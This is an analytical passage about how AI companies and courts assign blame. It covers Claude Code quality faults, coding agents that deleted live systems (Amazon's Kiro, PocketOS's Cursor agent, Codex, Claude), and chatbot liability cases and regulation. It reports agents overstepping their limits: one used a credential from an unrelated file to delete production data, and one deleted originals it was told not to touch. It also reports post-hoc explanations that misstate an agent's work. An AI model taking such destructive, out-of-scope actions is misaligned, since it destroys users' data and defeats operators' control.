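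### Anthropic's account of Claude Code

In spring 2026 programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic, like xAI, concluded that the cause was outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product and gives the dates of each.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because long waits could make the program seem frozen. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect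 customers who used the models directly through the API.

Willison (2026) summed this up by writing that the models "were not to blame". That is broadly fair, though the model had a part in the third problem. Anthropic added the length limit because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The line then harmed its coding. When Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed that this line had caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Testing two models is closer to the experiment that xAI's explanation needed, and the result suggests that the line was not harmful only to the newest one. (Both models came from Anthropic, so another company's model might have reacted differently.)

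Anthropic called the first change, a lower default setting, "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it. It could have blamed its users, most of whom kept the default, because it had announced the lower setting inside the program and anyone could raise it again with a short command. Anthropic also admitted that code reviews, automated tests and use by its own staff had all missed the bug in the second change. It reset subscribers' usage limits and promised to test every future change to the system prompt on each model separately.

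Candour of this kind is easier when the problem is worse code, which is much less embarrassing than praise for Hitler. Anthropic also took longer to explain itself. It began investigating complaints in early March and published its explanation in late April, while xAI published its statement within four days. xAI also apologized and quoted the harmful instructions. But Anthropic named the affected models, gave a measured result for the harmful line, and treated faults in the scaffold as faults in its product. A customer could use the dates Anthropic gave to work out which of the three problems might have affected a particular piece of work.

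## Coding agents that deleted live systems

The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 mostly produced worse code, which a programmer could check before using. Some businesses also let coding agents act directly on live production systems, where a bad command takes effect immediately. When an agent deletes something there, its maker can usually point to a person who gave it more access than it needed. That mistake is often real, and companies have used it to argue that the whole incident was user error.

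### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool that can act on a user's behalf, in July 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system in December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the computing set-up on which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

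Several Amazon employees said this was the second disruption in recent months to involve one of the company's AI tools. Three of them linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also said Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. They said the engineers in both cases had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

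Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were "user error, not AI error" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected". In a public statement, Amazon said that the disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in only one of AWS's 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

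These two accounts conflict less than Amazon's dispute with the newspaper suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and does not describe what Kiro or the engineer did. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, so the 13-hour figure rests on the newspaper's reporting.

The sharpest disagreement is about the earlier event. Amazon had told the Financial Times that this event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its public statement, it said the claim that a second event had "impacted AWS" was "entirely false". Both statements can be true if an event counts as affecting AWS only when it reaches customers, but someone who read only the public statement would probably conclude that there had been no second event.

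### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action, and it is right about access control. A role that lets Kiro delete a live environment also lets a tired engineer or a badly written script do so. Narrowing the role protects the system against all of them, whereas making Kiro more cautious would have left the role just as dangerous.

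But the role only made the deletion possible. Engineers often have permission to do destructive things and don't do them, so it also matters how likely each kind of user is to choose deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. It could test this by giving the same fault and the same permissions to a group of engineers and to repeated runs of Kiro, then counting how many in each group deleted the environment. If the engineers did so about as often, "coincidence" would be a fair description. (Rebuilding an environment is a standard repair in cloud computing, so the answer is not obvious.)

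Kiro's default of requesting authorisation before it acts does not fully answer the criticism either. The engineer's overly broad role gave Kiro the access it needed to delete the environment, but that does not explain why nobody stopped the deletion when Kiro should have asked first. Either the requests were off or somebody approved the step, and Amazon has not said which. If somebody approved it, we would also want to know whether the request made clear that Kiro was about to delete a live system.

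If the employees are right about permissions, Amazon had also made a policy choice that one engineer could not correct. An experienced person may need broad access for rare emergencies and use it carefully, but an agent that inherits this access has it during every routine task.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and gave staff more training. It said it made these changes because it tries to learn from every incident, not because the outage was serious. Companies should be able to add safeguards without being seen as admitting fault. But calling the outage "user error" leaves out that Amazon's own rules had not required peer review, which helped one engineer's mistake become an outage.

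The user here worked for Amazon, which had also built Kiro, ran the affected service and set the rules for changing it. Calling the outage user error therefore could not move responsibility to a customer. It could, however, protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells to other companies, as xAI's explanation could for Grok's model. It could also keep the outage out of a count of AI incidents, even though an agent reportedly chose the destructive step. (American reporting rules for medical devices, by contrast, count user error among the causes of a reportable event.)

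Amazon's wording was better in a separate dispute with the Financial Times over outages at its online store. The company said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI, but added that its own systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have. That explanation gives the company something to fix as well as giving the engineer something to avoid. Amazon also noted that the newspaper had corrected parts of its original report, which is a reason not to treat either side's account as settled.

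### PocketOS

Amazon controlled almost everything that went wrong in its case, but PocketOS, a small business that makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, depended on several suppliers. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost its production database in much the same way as the invented dental wholesaler lost its customer records.

PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, the agent found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file.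 It then sent Railway a single command that deleted the production data within nine seconds, apparently along with the backups.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

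Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab published the company's reply, which says the customer was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane had good reason to think they were lost. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparable account.

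Press reports misidentified the companies involved. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic". Crane, a paying Cursor customer, treats the two as separate companies and mentions cheaper models he could have used in Cursor instead of Claude. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) said that the agent had found an AWS key. Crane and Railway agree that it was a Railway token, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes it as a "long-lived account-scoped token" from a developer's machine.

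Such mistakes can lead people to complain to the wrong company. Someone who thinks Anthropic runs Cursor will not ask what Cursor's safeguards should have done, and someone who blames an AWS key will look for the weakness in Amazon's permissions instead of Railway's.

### Who controlled what at PocketOS

| Part | Who controlled it | How it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Anthropic | Claude chose to delete a volume without anyone asking it to |
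| Agent software | Cursor, with project rules from PocketOS | It let the model use a token from an unrelated file and run the command |
| Token | PocketOS created and stored it; Railway decided what it could do | It gave access to everything in the account |
| Hosting interface | Railway | It deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation or undo |
| Backups | Railway kept the volume's backups; PocketOS could keep its own copies elsewhere | PocketOS had no recent copy that it could restore by itself |

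Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, and the explanation may not describe what produced the action. The command itself is better evidence, and it shows that the agent took a destructive step outside its task with a credential meant for something else.

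The agent's reply also quotes one of its rules, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane is right that a rule in a prompt cannot enforce itself, but this one was also too narrow. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A careful engineer would see that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database, which the wording did not cover.

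He quotes Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands but does not say whether PocketOS had set the program to ask for approval before running one. If approval was required, Cursor's software failed badly. If PocketOS had turned approval off, Cursor could argue that PocketOS accepted some of the risk, though it would still have to explain why its advertised protections did not apply.

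Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He considers every Railway token to be effectively one with full control. Railway replies that it offers narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed access to production, and Railway mentions no limit on what project tokens can do there in its description of them. The tokens Crane requested, which would permit only particular operations, would therefore have solved more of the problem.

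Railway's explanation resembles Amazon's. The request had a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any script. But if a person or script could do the same damage, Railway needed an undo option even without AI agents. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had already reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied that deletions through this interface were immediate and permanent.

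Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made by hand in its dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, it extended this to deletions made by programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. Like a narrower role at AWS, the change protects customers from people, scripts and agents alike. If Railway had made this change after the earlier customer's report, PocketOS could probably have restored its database that afternoon.

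Each side says little about its own role. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, leaves the model for another article, and barely discusses why his company had no recent backup elsewhere. Railway admits faults in its token process and interface, but also blames the agent for misinterpreting its task and spends much of its post promoting its own tools for agents.

A public record can name the model, the agent and the host involved in an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists Railway's interface as a system implicated in the deletion, while the entry's title names Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6. A search for any of the three can therefore find the same event.

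### OpenAI and the deleted home folders

OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 and the Codex agent, so when users reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 running in Codex had deleted their files, OpenAI could not blame another company's model or scaffold. It could still have blamed the users, because at least some had turned on "full access" mode, which lets the agent run commands directly on a computer.

After investigating a handful of reports, OpenAI found that the deletions happened most often in full access mode, without a sandbox to limit what the agent could reach and without automatic review of its actions, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to create a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder. It then deleted the personal folder instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest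 mistake".

This explanation is better than Amazon's because it covers both the full access that put the user's files at risk and the model's error that deleted them. OpenAI also said that such deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem, and began steering users towards safer settings. A customer who chose full access had accepted a risk, but the agent was still at fault for confusing a temporary folder with a personal one.

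"An honest mistake" is still an odd description of a product fault, because it suggests a well-meaning employee whom we ought to forgive. Whether the model meant harm has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have found the fault in testing.

OpenAI had some warning of related behaviour. It reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, including by taking actions nobody had requested, though it seldom did so. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that, according to the card, the model could treat an action as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. This does not show that OpenAI foresaw the deleted home folders, because the model seems to have attempted something reasonable there and got a command wrong.

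The warning may be more relevant to another of the reported losses. In a screenshot that eWeek describes, the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared a database's tables. Confusion over $HOME would not obviously cause that. Sottiaux claimed only to have found the most common pattern, so a fix for home folders may not have resolved every report.

Later reports about GPT-5.6 also need a date and the product name. On 6 August, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the two by month, but a user who reports that "GPT-5.6 Sol" deleted a folder may not know that both versions exist.

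OpenAI asks for some of the missing details on Codex's public bug tracker. In a report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger claims that the agent caused more than $10,000 of damage. Nobody has verified this, but the report gives the Codex version, the model and the operating system, so OpenAI at least knows which combination to test.

An agent's model can change without the user choosing it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that Anthropic's safety software had switched a developer to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. The switch may have contributed to the loss. If it did, a report that named only the model the developer had selected would blame the wrong model, and Anthropic's decision about when to switch models would also be a contributing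 factor.

### Two deletions by Claude

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten such tasks without trouble. The eleventh involved a test copy containing 614 special Windows folders that pointed to the developer's real files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed these pointers and deleted what it found, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 from the working project. It also destroyed most of the stored history that could have restored them.

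Many readers on Reddit blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions, and a copy on another machine would have saved the work. But Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had explicitly told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original", though Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the account. The computer allowed the agent to change the originals, but the developer had forbidden it. Treating technical access as permission can turn almost any deletion into user error, because an agent can only delete what the computer lets it delete.

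That November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude disclosed this before Baude noticed. Claude listed the missing files, said it had not yet tried to recover them, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. He recovered them all.

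Disclosing a deletion immediately is valuable because it gives the user a better chance of reversing it. Claude's later apology was less informative. In it, Claude attributed the loss to "my own carelessness", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. That phrase leaves unclear whether the model misread the request, the software mishandled a file operation or Baude had granted more access than the task needed.

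Anthropic does not appear to have explained the deletion publicly. Cross reports that the exact model is unknown, as is the program it used to reach Baude's files. If the program was Anthropic's own, the company could probably identify both from its records. An apology generated by the model does not commit Anthropic to any account of what failed or to any repair.

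## Chatbot makers' defences in court

A company sued by a customer has to explain, in its own name, why it should not pay for what its chatbot did. Air Canada was one of the first to try. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount after his trip, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Air Canada refused the discount when he applied. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, according to Business Law Today.

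Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that Air Canada regarded the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", in a passage quoted in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, and it introduced the phrase with "in effect", though many later accounts present the theory as the airline's own. The theory would not have helped Air Canada much, because employers are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers, even though a human employee is a separate legal person.

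In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains that Air Canada's argument based on its contract terms failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

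Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly. The case left open whether clear contract terms, properly filed, would have protected the airline.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI's terms of use are central to its defence in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times.

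Adam used GPT-4o. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the excessively flattering update of 25 April 2025, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. His family's claims have to be based on the behaviour of earlier versions, which were also called GPT-4o.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI cited rules against using ChatGPT under the age of 18 without a parent's consent, using it for self-harm, or getting round its safeguards. It also relied on a clause limiting its liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries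 to find fault in everyone else", and that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Defendants normally list every defence they might want in their answer to a complaint, because they risk losing any they leave out. The wording of OpenAI's answer sounds callous, but the answer does not show which arguments the company would put to a jury.

### Rules, warnings and the user's own condition

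OpenAI claims that Adam broke its rules, that he did not act on ChatGPT's advice to seek help, and that he was already at risk. Each claim needs its own evidence.

For the rule-breaking to matter, OpenAI has to show that its rules applied to the teenager and that following them would have prevented the harm. California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts, so the terms may not bind him. It also matters how OpenAI enforced its age rule. Relevant evidence would include the age he gave, whether OpenAI asked for a parent's consent, and whether his conversations, which began with homework, made his age obvious. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that his parents agree with OpenAI that he got round the safeguards. The two sides can still dispute how much effort this took, and either could test it by having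 other people attempt it.

OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm may even count against the company, because it suggests that OpenAI anticipated this use. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

The argument about warnings is stronger. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. A jury would need to see when each message appeared and what ChatGPT wrote next, because a referral does little good if the model then returns to the dangerous subject. Comparing the number of referrals with the 1,275 mentions of suicide the family cites doesn't resolve the question, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. OpenAI would also need evidence that people in distress act on such messages. A warning must also address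 the danger that caused the harm, and telling users that ChatGPT can get facts wrong does not warn a teenager or his parents that long conversations with it might deepen his despair.

OpenAI's claim about Adam's condition is the hardest to assess from outside. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. A jury should know this if it is true, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, so this history does not show that he would have died without ChatGPT. To show that, OpenAI would need medical records, testimony from people who knew him, and the complete conversations. His parents need much the same evidence to show that ChatGPT made a substantial difference. Evidence of his vulnerability could also help them if he revealed it to ChatGPT and the system did not respond safely.

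OpenAI accuses the family of quoting "selective portions of his chats" and has given the court the full transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The seal protects the teenager's privacy but also prevents the public from checking either side's account. A jury that sees the full transcripts could divide responsibility, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver.

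### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

A jury is unlikely to hear the Raines' case soon. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with eleven other lawsuits, as recorded in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

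Grouping similar cases saves work and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. The lawyers who requested it argued that the cases involve the same product "(and even version)". That is doubtful if "version" means more than the name GPT-4o, because OpenAI had updated the model several times. People who used ChatGPT in January 2025 may have talked to a system that behaved quite differently from the one available that May. If the judge treats them as one product, OpenAI could reasonably object that evidence about one version is of little use in judging another. The plaintiffs could answer that only OpenAI knows exactly what changed and when, and that it should have to disclose this.

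In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have set a trial date for the Raines or ruled on OpenAI's defences.

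Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Blaming users will probably help OpenAI less in these cases because a state challenging advertising, as the California DMV did with Tesla, does not usually have to prove what caused a particular death.

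### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A family can argue that a chatbot is a defective product only if the court accepts that it is a product. The best-known ruling on this came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

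In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), heard in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the defendants argued that the chatbot app was a service and that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and a role-playing book. Judge Anne Conway followed that rule, but held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The alleged design faults included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters built to imitate human mannerisms. Conway cited an earlier Florida decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

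The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is easy to apply to age checks, which a company can add without changing anything a character writes. It is harder to apply to mannerisms, such as a character's insistence that it is a real person, because these are design choices expressed in words. Judge Conway did not settle the First Amendment question, writing only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

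Character.AI's users can also create characters, which might have let the company blame those users. But Garcia alleged that these characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defendants also argued that her failure-to-warn claim should fail because she had not said that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read warnings. The judge knew of no authority that required a parent to say so. The claim could still fail later if a family had ignored a clear warning, because under Florida law a warning that nobody read cannot have made a difference.

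### Google's part in Character.AI

Google said in its defence that the app belonged to another company. A spokesperson told Law360 that "Google and Character.AI are entirely separate" and that Google had not created or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and started Character Technologies. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Google rehired both men and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to their company's model.

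Judge Conway allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had supplied specialised computing services without which the app could not have existed. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to what Google had published. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted, because its employees had studied the dangers of such models. Neither ruling depended on Google later rehiring the people who made the app, and an employer does not become responsible for a product just by hiring its makers.

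At this stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The case never went to trial, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on terms they have not published. The order therefore shows that these claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them, but not that a jury would have found the app defective or traced the defect to Google.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

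European countries have largely settled by legislation whether software is a product. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, they must write a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must generally prove that a defect in the product caused the harm.

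Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product whether people install it or use it online, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A chatbot maker would therefore gain little in Europe by calling its app a service.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer controlled its integration. An injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then argue about their shares. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability to the injured person by saying that the model came from a supplier. The model's developer still has a defence if the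 fault lay in the design of the finished product, for example in another company's scaffold. To prove this, it would need the kind of evidence about model and scaffold that xAI did not publish about Grok.

The rules on updates are the most relevant to version boundaries. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is unavailable if the defect came from software still under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control. A company that changes its chatbot after release will therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the original version was safe, whether or not the name or number changed.

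A product that an update substantially modifies also counts as newly placed on the market on the day of the update. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if it is substantially updated in 2027. Lawyers will probably disagree about which updates are substantial, and developers will have a reason to call theirs minor.

### Which defences survive in Europe?

A clause like OpenAI's limit on liability would fail, because companies cannot exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract, as Product Law Perspective (2026) notes. Rules of use would also carry less weight, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse and the foreseeable behaviour of children. A company could still show that someone used its chatbot in a way nobody could have expected.

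Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, but courts consider a product's presentation and labelling when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect. A label such as "beta" could presumably count in the same way, though it would give little support to a company that also advertised the product as reliable.

The injured person's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation. If someone else, such as another company, contributed to the harm, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A company can also still argue that a user's existing condition caused the harm, because the claimant has to prove causation. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This might help a family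 in the Raines' position, but a company could still rebut the presumption with medical evidence.

Chatbot makers may have a stronger defence in the rule that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the older directive, rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is likewise only information. The better answer is probably that the software producing the reply is a product and, unlike a newspaper, composes new advice for each reader. No European court appears to have decided this for a chatbot.

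The directive also covers only some kinds of loss, including death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover a lost discount on a plane ticket, so Moffatt would have no claim under it. It covers the destruction of private data but not of data used for professional purposes. Someone could therefore use it if a coding agent deleted their family photographs, but PocketOS and the invented dental wholesaler would have to rely on their contracts or on national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

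## The US crash-reporting order for automated driving

In 2021 NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation within days, whoever was at fault. The regulator needs to hear about a crash while the evidence is fresh, but courts can take years to establish what caused a death, and many cases settle before they do. NHTSA has amended the order three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

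The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, so individual drivers and unlisted companies have no duty to report. It covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). They include carmakers, operators of driverless fleets, and suppliers such as Mobileye and Nvidia. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

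### What triggers a report

A company must report a serious crash on a public road within five calendar days of receiving notice of it, if the automation was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", or if an air bag opened in any vehicle in the crash. For an automated driving system (ADS), meaning Level 3 or above, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle in it had to be towed.

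These conditions apply regardless of fault. If a truck runs into the back of a Tesla on Autopilot and the truck driver goes to hospital, Tesla has to report it. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if it allegedly braked for no reason and made two vehicles behind it collide.

ADS companies must also report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies do not have to report near misses, which some commenters wanted to include, because NHTSA decided this would create too much extra work for them.

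### Four definitions that are hard to evade

Without the 30-second window, a company could often avoid reporting a crash because its system was off at the moment of impact. NHTSA's definition of "engaged" also includes attempts to switch the system on that the car rejected or aborted. For example, a driver might press the button and look away, believing the car is steering, when the system didn't switch on. The log will show that the system never drove, but confusion about who was driving may have caused the crash. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of "engaged" among the key changes in that year's amendment.

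"Notice" covers information from any source, including vehicle data, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company has notice once it receives allegations that would meet the reporting criteria, even if it has not verified them, so it cannot delay reporting until it has investigated. NHTSA's older early-warning rules are much weaker. They require carmakers to report only once a quarter, and to report a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). The older reports also do not identify which cars have driving automation.

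NHTSA treats a prototype as an automated driving system (ADS) if its maker intends the mature version to be one, so a company cannot reclassify it as driver assistance by putting a safety operator on board. Bryant Walker Smith made much the same argument about Full Self-Driving in California.

The definition still depends on what the maker intends, which outsiders can rarely check. In *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, Tesla writes that the Level 2 classification reflects its design intent and "not the system's technological capability". This is a fair reading of the SAE standard, which Tesla quotes. Under this reading, the software can improve a great deal without changing its reporting category. To reclassify it, NHTSA would probably need evidence of Tesla's plans, such as internal documents. But the classification matters less under the federal order than in California,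 because the order covers Level 2 systems too.

NHTSA counts driving software as vehicle equipment and its developer as a manufacturer. If one company builds a car and another supplies the software, neither can avoid the duty to report a crash by saying that it made only a part. Since June 2025, only one of them has to file a report, unless the other has materially different information. Each company is still responsible for making sure that someone has reported the crash.

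### A towed car under four rules

The difference between Level 2 and ADS matters more than it used to. In a hypothetical case, a car's automation switches off ten seconds before the car hits a guardrail on a public road. Nobody is hurt and no air bag opens, but the car has to be towed. The company learns all this the same day.

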